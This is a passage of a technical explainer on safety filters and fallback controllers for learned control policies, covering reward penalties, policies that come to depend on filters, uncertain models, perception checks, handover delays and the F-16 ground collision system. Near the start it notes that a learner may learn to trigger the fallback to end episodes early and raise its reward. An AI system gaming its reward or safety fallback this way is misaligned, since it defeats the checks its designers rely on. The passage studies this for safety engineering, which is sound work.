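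$$r' = r - w\,|a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}}|.$$

With $w = 0.1$, the car loses 0.65 points for accelerating, 0.45 for coasting and 0.25 for braking gently, so the learner can improve step by step. Markgraf and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none.

Another remedy is to record the corrected action in the training data instead of the proposed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the critic, which would otherwise attribute the corrected action's results to the proposed action. However, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a critic trained this way estimates the value of the filtered system. It learns that braking at 4.5 m/s² works but has no data on what happens if the car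 coasts.

Training can also end the episode when the fallback takes over, as SOOPER does in its simulated episodes, so that relying on the fallback normally reduces the learner's total reward. But if most steps have negative reward, ending early increases the total, and the learner may learn to trigger the fallback. The same problem arises when episodes end at a constraint violation, and one team added 5 to the reward at every step of a pendulum task to avoid it.

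### 880 agents with the filter on and off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether policies trained with a safety filter come to depend on it. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, and tested every final policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that tightened as it approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to about 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

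Two of the four filter types switched to a base controller, and two corrected the action as little as possible. Within each pair, one found the safe region from a formula and the other by simulating the base controller. Hamilton and colleagues compared five training configurations: no filter, a penalty for violations without a filter, a filter alone, a filter with a penalty for interventions, and a filter with corrected actions in the data. They ran the comparison with two learning algorithms, PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent actions, and SAC, which also reuses older data.

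The table gives some of the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking. The last column shows the number of steps per episode that violated a constraint when the filter was off.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, violations penalised | 67–91% | 68–93% | about 1 |
| Switch by formula, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
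| Switch by formula, penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Switch by formula, corrected actions | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| Switch by simulation, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switch by simulation, penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Minimal correction by formula, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Minimal correction by formula, penalty | 93% | 80% | 153 |

With a simulation-based switch and no penalty, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the filter was off, and the spacecraft broke the speed limit on 148 of the 176 steps in an average episode. In the second row, the success rate hardly changed, but the spacecraft was in violation on two thirds of its steps, so someone who checked only whether it docked would have missed its dependence on the filter.

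The penalty removed nearly all violations with the formula-based switch but not with the other filters in the table, possibly because it was so small. Docking earned 1 point and each intervention subtracted 0.001, so the 199 interventions per episode in the last row subtracted only 0.2. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the penalty. In three dimensions, the same penalty worked with three of the four filter types. These agents docked in roughly 90% of tests with or without the filter, and violations fell to between one and six steps per episode. The fourth filter overrode practically every action, and its agents never docked without it.

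Training PPO on the filter's corrected actions mostly failed. This is likely because PPO adjusts the probability of actions as if the policy had chosen them, when the filter chose some of them. Even on the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted only 65 of 200 steps on average without the filter. The other PPO agents trained with a filter kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps without it, even when trained with no penalty. That is unsurprising, since the reward falls as the pendulum tilts, so agents can learn to satisfy the constraint from the reward alone.

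Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter, partly by chance, because agents trained identically except for the random seed could differ. The evidence for SAC is thin because its agents rarely docked in any configuration, and the designers had chosen the reward values for PPO. Across all experiments, training without a filter and penalising violations was the most reliable method, although with PPO, training with both a filter and a penalty often did better. Engineers can train without a filter in a simulator, where violations do no damage, but they need one when training on a real machine. Four groups of agents trained with the unfiltered method docked in 68% to 93% of tests, so gaps of that size elsewhere in the table could also be due to chance.

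*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result from a game in which two snakes compete for apples. Agents trained with a shield did better while it was on. With the shield off, the agent trained without one did better than all of them, including those penalized 100 points during training for every blocked move.

### Newer attempts to remove the filter

Later results depend heavily on the method. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter and a reward for actions that satisfied the filter's condition. The robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

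Removing the fallback safely is harder with teams of robots. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles. After training with SAC behind a filter, the robots reached all their goals without the filter but collided in 98.3% of episodes. The CBF-RL recipe did well with one robot, but with three robots that had momentum, it led to collisions in 23% to 67% of episodes, depending on the number of obstacles and how much the robots could see.

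Gadipudi and colleagues first trained the policy only on the actions the robots had executed, which cut collisions from 98.3% to 8%. But with sixteen robots, every episode still included a collision. The filter had kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the data contained no examples of how to escape one. They then generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's action in each and trained the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter these states, so training stays free of collisions.

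Robots trained this way, each seeing only its surroundings, had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. This is strong evidence, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 600 episodes. The policy did worse in larger teams, and with twenty robots in random positions, 3.3% of episodes included a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the collision probability for robots without momentum, provided the artificial states cover the situations the robots meet later.

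*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) reports a different kind of removal test. Its policies choose a control action and how long to wait before the next one, since longer waits save communication. If the machine is predicted to tilt too far, a base controller takes over and the shortest wait applies. The learner loses 100 points for each override.

Disabling the override and its penalty shortened the average wait and let the machines stray further from their targets:

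| Task | Average wait with the filter | Average wait without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The comparison appears to be between policies trained with and without the filter. If so, it measures how much the filter helps learning, not how a finished policy behaves with the filter off. The filter helped because it let the learner try long waits without losing control. When Haroon and colleagues kept a penalty but removed the override, the planar quadrotor tilted past the threshold on 35% of steps.

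They also trained a policy for a three-dimensional quadrotor that never triggered the filter, even with the mass changed by 30% or with added disturbances. Switching the filter off would have changed nothing in those tests. But a low intervention rate under one set of conditions may not hold under others. The cart-pole policy triggered the filter on 0.04% of steps under normal conditions and on 14% when the simulated mass was 30% lower.

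### Learning only from safe examples

It might seem enough to show a policy nothing but safe behaviour. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, tested this with two large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. They set the limits for each arm joint from the smallest and largest positions in the demonstrations, and the speed limits from the largest change between two steps. Every demonstration therefore met the constraints by design. They then fine-tuned both models on these demonstrations and measured the share of steps in simulation that respected all the limits:

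| Task | π0.5, position limits | Fast-WAM, position limits | π0.5, position and speed limits | Fast-WAM, position and speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 83.6% | 15.1% | 82.9% | 13.7% |
| Place a shoe | 20.4% | 5.9% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Hang a mug | 64.6% | 39.7% | 57.4% | 35.2% |
| Place an empty cup | 37.0% | 31.3% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Average | 51.4% | 23.0% | 48.1% | 20.0% |

Fast-WAM completed more tasks than π0.5, 83% against 75% on average, although far fewer of its steps were within the limits.

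A violation here means that a joint left the range seen in the demonstrations, not that the arm hit something. Several position limits are exactly zero, probably because a joint rested there, so a tiny error on the wrong side counts as a violation. A step also fails if any of the twelve joints is out of range. If the joints erred independently, a 95% success rate for each would leave only 54% of steps safe. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can learn from perfectly compliant examples and break the limits constantly, because small errors can cross the limits when the examples lie right at the boundary.

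Ma and colleagues' own method keeps a safeguard in the model during both fine-tuning and use. The safeguard shortens any movement that would cross a limit. It kept every step within the limits and lowered the average success rate by at most about one percentage point. But the training signal has to pass through the safeguard. When they blocked the part that passes through its scaling factor, every step still stayed within the limits, but success on the shoe-placing task fell from 98% to 3%.

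A filter can also help policies that never trained with one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter with an exact simulator to several robot policies and raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points.

### Switching the filter off or loosening it

Operators are most tempted to disable a filter that intervenes often, but frequent intervention can mean either that the filter is overcautious or that the policy depends on it. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task, agents trained without a filter triggered the formula-based minimal-correction filter on 135 steps per episode, yet broke a constraint on only about one step per episode when it was off. Agents trained with that filter and the penalty triggered it on 199 steps per episode and broke a constraint on 153 when it was off. Engineers can tell which case they have by switching the filter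 off in a simulator and counting violations under both normal and changed conditions.

Loosening the filter carries the same risk, because a policy that depends on it will drive up to the new boundary. Suppose engineers think a car's filter brakes too early, so they set its assumed deceleration to 8 m/s², although the brakes deliver only 6. At 20 m/s, a filter that switches to full braking at the last moment now waits until the gap is 25 metres. A policy that leaves all the braking to the filter reaches that point and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. A policy that had learned to brake earlier would not be affected by the change.

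A filter can also drop out by accident, for instance when its computer crashes or a software update bypasses it. The machine should then fall back on the base controller, not the learned policy, just as Bastani treats a check that runs out of time as a refusal. If the filter intervenes too often, engineers can retrain the policy to need fewer interventions, or improve the base controller so that the filter can safely wait longer before intervening.

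## What makes a verified base controller stop being safe?

The proof behind a base controller guarantees safety only while its assumptions hold. The earlier proof assumed a correct model, accurate sensing, a recoverable starting state and a timely handover to the base controller. In traffic, it also needs a forecast of what other road users will do. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the proof is correct, and the usual fixes reduce performance.

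### The example car on a wet road

The filter in the example car assumes that the brakes deliver 6 m/s². If rain lowers this to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 33.3 to 50 metres, but the filter still uses 33.3. At a gap of 40 metres it leaves the learned policy in control, although the car can no longer stop in time. If the base controller braked fully at that moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the learned policy coasts instead, the filter does not intervene until the gap is 34 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. On a dry road, braking at 34 metres would stop the car 0.7 metres short of the obstacle.

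The simplest repair is to plan for the worst case, which engineers call adding a *robust margin*. A filter that assumes braking of 4 m/s² is safe in the rain, but on a dry road at 20 m/s it requires a gap of 50 metres when 33.3 would be enough. At a gap of 40 metres, it limits the car to 17.9 m/s instead of 21.9. Covering ice as well, where the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s², raises the required gap at 20 m/s to 200 metres and lowers the maximum speed at 40 metres to 8.9 m/s. Each harsher condition the engineers cover shrinks the recoverable set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that, in linear systems, designing for a larger disturbance also lets the system recover from further outside its safe set.

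Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a small drone that had to approach a wall to insert a payload while keeping a minimum height, a minimum distance from the wall and a limited tilt. The drone was about 59% heavier than in the controller's model. An ordinary backup control barrier function using that model intervened too late, and the drone sank below its minimum height.

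Their repair starts from known ranges for the uncertain quantities, here six of them, including mass, air resistance and gravity. The computer estimates these quantities in flight and keeps a guaranteed limit on each estimate's error. It then simulates the base controller with the current estimates and subtracts a margin from the predicted room. One way to compute the margin is to bound how far the real path can stray from the simulated one after a time $\tau$:

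$$\delta(\tau) = \int_0^\tau e^{L(\tau-s)}\, d(s)\, ds.$$

Here $d$ is the largest error that the unknown quantities can cause in the rate of change, and $L$ limits how quickly two nearby runs can drift apart. If $d$ is constant and $L$ is 1 per second, the formula gives a five-second manoeuvre a margin 86 times as large as a one-second manoeuvre. This can be far too cautious. For a car whose braking is uncertain by a fixed amount, the error in position grows only with the square of the time, so it is 25 times as large after five seconds as after one. Daş and colleagues note that engineers can tighten the bound when they know more about the system.

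The margins are largest at the start, when the computer has the least information, and they can be so large that no state passes the test. Engineers can then shorten the simulated manoeuvre or narrow the initial ranges. If the filter finds no permitted action during flight, the base controller takes over. In the simulation, the drone stayed within all its limits, and the margins shrank as the estimates improved.

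### What a machine can learn about its own model

A margin based on data is smaller than one based on the worst case, but the data have to include the relevant situation. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) measures the model's error by the *barrier loss*, which is how much less room the system has after a step than the model predicted. If the example car brakes fully on the wet road at 20 m/s, the barrier loss is 0.66 metres after a tenth of a second. If it coasts, the loss is zero, because the model predicts coasting correctly on any surface. The model could therefore show almost no prediction error during an hour of driving in the rain and still be wrong about the brakes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes more generally that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid.

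*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses how far safe data collection can go. Much like Shi and colleagues' algorithm, its method allows an action only if every state it might lead to is safe. The allowed region grows as data make the model more certain, and stops growing when it yields no data that would improve the model. In experiments on classic control tasks, this took a few iterations and caused no violations.

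They also prove that such growth is impossible unless data from inside the allowed region carry information about what lies outside it, which requires assuming that the system's behaviour changes gradually. Data from gentle braking on dry asphalt can help predict harder braking on the same asphalt, but not braking on a patch of ice round the next bend. For that, a car would need another source of information, such as a thermometer or a road-weather service.

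### An obstacle that neither controller knows about

The filter simulates the base controller against only the obstacles it knows about, so a correct model of the brakes does not help if an obstacle is missing. If a neural network has overlooked a parked lorry and the filter relies on that network's output, the simulated car passes through the lorry without a violation, and the filter accepts the learned policy's action. The base controller could have stopped the car, but the filter does not switch to it. Running several copies of the network would not help, because they would all miss the same obstacles.

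*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and finds that in each, the driving software had missed or disregarded something in the vehicle's path. Its architecture, also called Perception Simplex, extends the Simplex idea from control to sensing. A neural network handles normal driving while a simple geometric program works directly on data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. If the program finds an obstacle in the car's path that the network has missed, the car brakes to a stop.

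The geometric program does much less than the network, which is why engineers can verify it. It does not need to know whether an object is a lorry or a wall, because avoiding a collision only requires knowing which parts of the road are occupied. It goes through the laser points in each direction, from the nearest outwards, and computes the slope between neighbouring points. On flat ground the slope stays near zero, and a jump of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle. From the geometry of the beams, Bansal and colleagues derive how tall an object must be for the program to be certain to detect it at a given distance. In simplified form the condition is

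$$y \ge ax + b,$$

where $y$ is the object's height, $x$ its distance, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the sensor. The condition gives a guaranteed detection distance for the lowest obstacle that matters, and the braking distance turns this into a maximum safe speed.

Bad weather shortens a lidar's range, which lowers the speed from which a car can stop in time. One lidar reaches 75 metres in clear air. If it could detect an obstacle at that distance, a car that reacts at once and brakes at 6 m/s² could travel at 30 m/s. As a rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth, and 7.5 metres allows about 9.5 m/s. Dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 0.75 metres. The roof sensor's nearest beam meets the ground only after 6.7 metres, so the program gets no ground points to start from and its guarantee no longer holds.

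The guarantee also excludes very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces, and obstacles with a slope of less than 10 degrees. Overestimating the distance to an obstacle can cause a crash, as in the earlier example of a sensor that reported 40 metres instead of 35, while underestimating it only makes the car brake early. Engineers therefore need a proven limit on the size of overestimates and have to subtract it from every measured distance.

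### Letting the safety layer use the neural network

Perception Simplex treats everything in view as if it were in the vehicle's own lane, so a car parked at the roadside can make the vehicle stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) aims to avoid such stops by letting the two layers exchange information. The safety layer can alert the planner to a missed obstacle so that the planner can steer round it, and the safety layer brakes only if the new plan is still unsafe. The neural network also sends lane positions to the safety layer. The vehicle then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest.

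Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to rely on an unverified network, because an error could then disable both. Bansal and colleagues work out when an exception is harmless, using a graph of the software in which each arrow shows where an error can spread. The safety layer must not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector. Suppose a faulty preprocessing step corrupts the detector. This cannot cause a crash in the original design, because the safety layer does not use that step. If it did, the crash probability would rise from zero to $f_1 f_3$, where $f_1$ is the probability that a detector error leads to an unsafe action and $f_3$ is the probability that the faulty step also misleads the safety layer.

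This rule allows lane detection because neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. The guarantee against a missed obstacle therefore still holds as long as the detected lanes are correct. If both outputs are wrong, the new design is worse than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe action half the time, a missed obstacle does so half the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The probability of an unsafe outcome is then 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with the new design and 75% with no safety layer.

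Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway, much as a car with broken brakes is. This is reasonable for a single lane error, but it gives little indication of how often lane and obstacle errors occur together. In their test system, the same network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Bad input could corrupt both at once, and the graph rule does not exclude this because it only checks whether one output feeds the other. Bansal and colleagues exclude sensor failures by assumption.

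They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a parked obstacle, no other traffic and clear weather. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. Each set-up had ten runs:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs completed | Average time of completed runs |
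|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 100% | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0% | 10% | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0% | 70% | 15.1 s |

The car did not complete any run with the obstacle in the lane under either safety layer, because a run ended once the car braked to a halt. The network in CARLA could not accept new constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs, when the planner began to change lanes early enough.

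The experiments show that lane information removes many needless stops, but they do not test a wrong lane estimate, the case in which the new design is riskier. The proof also requires obstacles to be stationary or moving away, as on a motorway with separated carriageways.

### When the certified region is too small or wrong

Even with good sensors and a good model, engineers have to know which states the base controller can recover from. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing designs for guaranteeing recovery with no deadline and only from a small region. They build both the deadline and the size of the region into the design.

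A base controller's safe region often depends on the surroundings. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, studied a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement. Whether a base controller can bring the robot back to the path depends on how the path bends, and a region that is safe for every possible bend would be very small. They therefore divided the bends into groups before deployment and computed a region for each. While driving, the robot estimates which bends lie ahead and uses only the states that are safe for all of them.

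They also use two base controllers, one that drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and one that drives at 1.5 m/s. The learned policy may act if either could recover, and the robot can switch between them during the recovery. In simulation, the combination let the robot stray 0.44 metres from the path on average before intervening, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single controllers. The gain is modest, and the computation took about 100 minutes per controller, although the robot has to do it only once.

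The more important result concerns what happened when the robot left the mathematical model. Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering to see whether the base controller would save the robot. The filter checked whether the state one step ahead, 0.05 seconds later, was still inside the certified region. In 4,000 runs with the same equations as in the proof, the largest deviation was 0.98 metres, so the limit held. A simulator with wheel slip and a real robot gave different results:

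| How far ahead the filter looked | Largest deviation, simulator with wheel slip | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The robot's certificate left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the real base controller needed more room than the proof allowed. Looking further ahead provides that room by making the filter intervene earlier. On circular paths, a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds appeared to be enough in simulation, but the real robot broke the limit three times in 129 interventions. At 0.75 seconds, it stayed within the limit in every test. On an urban track, with a neural network that had learned to drive from a person's example, a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds kept the robot within 0.41 metres in three runs.

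The longer look-ahead was chosen by trial rather than proved safe, and Jäger and colleagues suggest putting the missing physics into the certificate instead. The robot's estimate of how sharply the path bends can also fail. Averaging over many points on the path can hide a sharp turn and make the region too large, while averaging over few points makes the estimate noisy and causes false alarms.

### Not knowing which starting states are safe

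The proof requires a recoverable starting state, and for complicated machines nobody has a list of such states. This causes a problem for learned base controllers, as So and colleagues show. Suppose engineers want to train one to drive a car in all weather. If they train mostly on typical days, it may fail in a snowstorm that a better controller would have handled. If they always train on the worst case, they may pick an icy road and a speed at which every controller crashes. All controllers then score equally badly, so the learner gets no information about how to handle milder conditions.

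The method searches for solvable starting conditions during training. In a system without randomness, a single safe run proves that a condition is solvable, but a crash doesn't prove it unsolvable, because a better controller might have avoided it. The method therefore trains a classifier that gives failures less weight than successes, and concentrates training on conditions that are unsolved or were solved before but are now going badly. On simulated tasks, the resulting controllers were safe from over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than those of the best earlier method. The classifier only estimates which conditions are solvable, so engineers should use it to find gaps in a base controller's coverage, not to define the recoverable set.

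### A handover that comes too late

As with the slow brakes in the earlier example, the car keeps moving at full speed during any delay between measuring the gap and braking. At 20 m/s, a total delay of half a second adds 10 metres, so the car needs 43.3 metres to stop on a dry road and 60 on a wet one. A delay that long is plausible, since the lidar in Bansal and colleagues' CARLA tests delivered only two measurements a second.

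*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most analyses treat the filter's calculation as instantaneous, although an action can become unsafe while it is still being calculated. The paper's filter starts a calculation early enough that the previous action stays safe until a fixed moment, when the new one takes effect. In a simulated spacecraft approach, this kept the craft safe with fewer calculations than a filter that recalculated at regular intervals with a margin for delay.

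Small filters run quickly. Jäger and colleagues measured an average of 0.03 milliseconds and a worst case of 4.1 in a 50-millisecond control cycle, and the worst case is the figure that matters. Large learned filters can be much slower. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter built on a vision-language model that took more than four times its 50-millisecond limit. The simulator paused until the filter had finished, but a car at 20 m/s would travel more than 4 metres in that time. The paper suggests skipping the search for an action close to the learned policy's and executing the safe controller directly, which was faster and still gave acceptable task performance.

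### Rapid switching

A filter can also switch to the base controller in time but return control to the learned policy too soon, which leads to the rapid alternation described earlier. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an alternative to hysteresis, a minimum *dwell time* during which the base controller keeps control so that the system can settle. *Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions* (2025) notes that blocking switches in this way may delay necessary ones. In a safety filter, the wait should therefore apply only to the return to the learned policy. If it also delayed the switch to the base controller by a second, the example car would travel 20 metres before the base controller took over.

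Sensor noise has a similar effect near the edge of the safe region, where tiny errors turn the constraint on and off. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows in simulation that smoothing the measurements to reduce the noise can disable the filter completely. Its filter controlled how quickly the acceleration changed, and it computed the effect of each command on the safety measure. After smoothing, a command no longer had any immediate effect on the smoothed measure, so the filter's condition did not depend on the command. None of the runs was safe, and the vehicle overshot the boundary by 176 metres on average. Adding a safety distance instead kept every run safe but left extreme chattering in the commands. Building the smoothing into the safety measure kept every run safe with smooth commands.

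An active safety filter can destabilise a system without any switching, because its corrections change how the whole system responds. In *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) show that this can happen while the constraint still holds. For example, a car might keep its distance from an obstacle but swerve more and more widely. For linear systems with one constraint, they calculate how much extra delay or gain error the filtered system tolerates.

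### Obstacles that move differently from the forecast

If the obstacle is instead another car approaching at 10 m/s, the example car still needs 33.3 metres and 3.3 seconds to stop, and the other car covers another 33.3 metres in that time. Even a gap of 66.7 metres only postpones the collision if the other driver does not brake, because standing still is safe only when nothing is coming.

*Predictive control* handles moving obstacles by planning several seconds ahead, applying the first action and then planning again with new measurements. Its safety proof relies on an assumption about successive forecasts, which Prignoli, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications*, examine for motorway driving. Let $\sigma_{n|k}$ be the nearest position that the vehicle ahead might occupy at time $n$, according to the forecast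 made at time $k$. The assumption is

$$\sigma_{n|k+1} \ge \sigma_{n|k},$$

which means that a new forecast never places the other vehicle closer than the old one did. If this holds, the rest of the old plan remains safe, as in the argument for gatekeeper. A forecast that includes every physically possible movement satisfies the assumption, but it makes the car extremely cautious. A forecast of normal driving fails as soon as someone cuts in.

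Prignoli and colleagues' controller keeps to comfort limits in normal driving, such as a generous following distance and gentle braking, and relaxes them in a fixed order when a forecast turns out to be wrong. It first allows a shorter gap, then harder braking, and finally a sharp lane change. To save time, neural networks estimate how far each limit must be relaxed and whether that will be enough. The method worked in two simulated cut-ins based on recorded traffic data. In one, the car braked harder than its comfort limit, and in the other it changed lanes because braking would not have been enough.

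The reserve can absorb only a limited forecast error. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s cuts in 15 metres ahead of the example car, which is travelling at 20 m/s. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², the example car needs a gap of 16.7 metres to match the other's speed, so it would hit it. At 6 m/s² it needs 8.3 metres and avoids a collision. But if the other driver also brakes at 6 m/s², the gap closes at a steady 10 m/s and the cars collide after 1.5 seconds. If the forecast error exceeds what the reserve can absorb, Prignoli and colleagues' algorithm reports a failure and stops, and the proof no longer provides a safe action. Their proof also assumes a bound on the error of the neural network that sets the relaxed limits, so that bound has to be checked too.

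### Checks for each premise

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing down the conditions a component relies on, such as sensor quality, weather and maximum delay, and making the component report when they no longer hold. For a base controller, engineers can test each premise before deployment and monitor it afterwards:

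| Premise | Test before deployment | Monitor in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Run the base controller on the real machine with the heaviest load and the worst surface it may meet, and set the margin from the worst result | Record how much less room each braking or recovery left than the model predicted |
| The machine sees the hazard | List every sensor and program that the two controllers share, then delete obstacles from the learned policy's input and see whether the car still stops | Compare the two detectors, and lower the top speed when the visible range falls |
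| The region is right | Start the base controller from many states near the region's edge, under varied conditions, and count failures | Refuse to start the learned policy outside the region |
| The handover comes in time | Measure the longest delay from sensor to brake on the actual computer under full load, and freeze the filter on purpose | Let the base controller take over if an answer is late, and count switches per minute |
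| Others move as forecast | Replay recorded cut-ins and emergency stops | Count how often a new forecast places an obstacle closer than the last one did |

A monitor has to raise the alarm while the system can still respond safely. Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s, 48 metres from the obstacle, when it detects that the road is wet. Even if the base controller brakes at once, the car will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. The car therefore has to slow down when rain becomes likely, before braking confirms that the road is wet.

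## Does the assumption hold for aircraft autopilots?

Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues listed autopilots among the systems that have a safe base controller, and there is good evidence for this in aviation. The ground collision system in F-16 fighters has saved at least eleven aircraft. But its guarantee is weaker than the proof's, because an aeroplane cannot stop and because the designers leave the pilot in control whenever the system's data are in doubt.

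### Flying has to continue

Flight suits the proof in several ways. Over the next few seconds, an aircraft's path depends mostly on its speed, attitude, weight and thrust, which the onboard computers measure or estimate. Engineers can check their model of the aircraft's motion against thousands of hours of flight data. The ground does not move, so a filter that guards against hitting it needs an accurate map but does not have to predict where it will be. The sky above is usually empty, and pilots have long known to get away from the ground by leveling the wings and pulling up.

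An aeroplane needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, and below a certain speed it stalls and falls, so the base controller has to keep flying. The small safe set $S_0$, which for the car meant standing still with the brakes on, becomes steady level or climbing flight above the terrain. This set is not strictly forward invariant, because there may be a mountain 20 kilometres ahead and the fuel runs out after a few hours. A pull-up therefore keeps the aircraft safe only temporarily, and a pilot or an automatic system still has to land it.

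### The altitude a pull-up needs

An aircraft that pulls up at constant speed $V$ follows an arc of a circle with radius $V^2/a$, where $a$ is its net acceleration across the flight path. If it starts in a dive of angle $\theta$ and the pull begins after a delay $\tau$, it loses

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2(1-\cos\theta)}{a} + V\tau\sin\theta.$$

The first term plays the part of the car's braking distance and the second that of its reaction distance. A pull of 5 g leaves about 4 g of net acceleration, or 39 m/s², because gravity takes up the rest. At 250 m/s the radius is then about 1,590 metres, and the losses are as follows:

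| Dive angle | Altitude lost in the pull | Altitude lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 43 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 125 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 217 m |

To pull out of a 30° dive, the aircraft needs 213 metres of altitude if it reacts at once and 338 metres if it reacts after one second. If it is banked or upside down, it has to roll upright first, and the time spent rolling has roughly the same effect as a delay in reacting.

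The formula roughly matches one real recovery. According to EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'*, an F-22 pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020, and the aircraft was 42° nose down at 800 mph when the automatic system took over at 4,520 feet. Its lowest point was 1,730 feet, so it lost about 850 metres. The formula gives about 840 metres with 4 g of net acceleration and no delay. The agreement is partly luck, since the formula ignores the roll and any change of speed.

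### How the F-16 system chooses its moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly simulates its recovery maneuver during flight. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes three phases in the prediction. The aircraft first continues its current motion while the system reacts, then the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g, and finally the aircraft climbs away. The model accounts for the aircraft's mass, the equipment it carries and the available thrust.

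The computer then compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights. It scans an area around the predicted path, to allow for errors in position, and keeps only the highest point in each distance band. These points form a worst-case profile of the terrain ahead. If the simulated recovery would come too close to this profile, the autopilot takes control and flies the recovery. This is essentially model predictive shielding with a pilot in place of the learned policy, and it needs no extra sensors.

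"Too close" means within a buffer that allows for errors in the aircraft's position, the recovery model, the map and the timing. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details*, which documents open-source software of this kind, gives a buffer of only a couple of hundred feet.

The intervention has to come late, or pilots would not tolerate it. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives the accepted description of a good recovery as "timely and aggressive". The autopilot should use the strongest permitted command, and the lowest point of the recovery should just touch the buffer. A stronger recovery lets the filter intervene later. An F-16 can pull 9 g, which would halve the 213 metres, but the recovery also has to stay within what the pilot can withstand.

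Test pilots measured how late a recovery began by its *available reaction time*, which is how much longer it could have been delayed before it was too late. They used seconds instead of metres because a safe height depends on speed and dive angle. Skoog's plan started with a minimum of 4 seconds and lowered it to 3, then 2, then 1.5. At 250 m/s in a 30° dive, an aircraft loses about 190 metres of height in 1.5 seconds.

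### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system may only manoeuvre the aircraft if it is reasonably certain that this will not make things worse.
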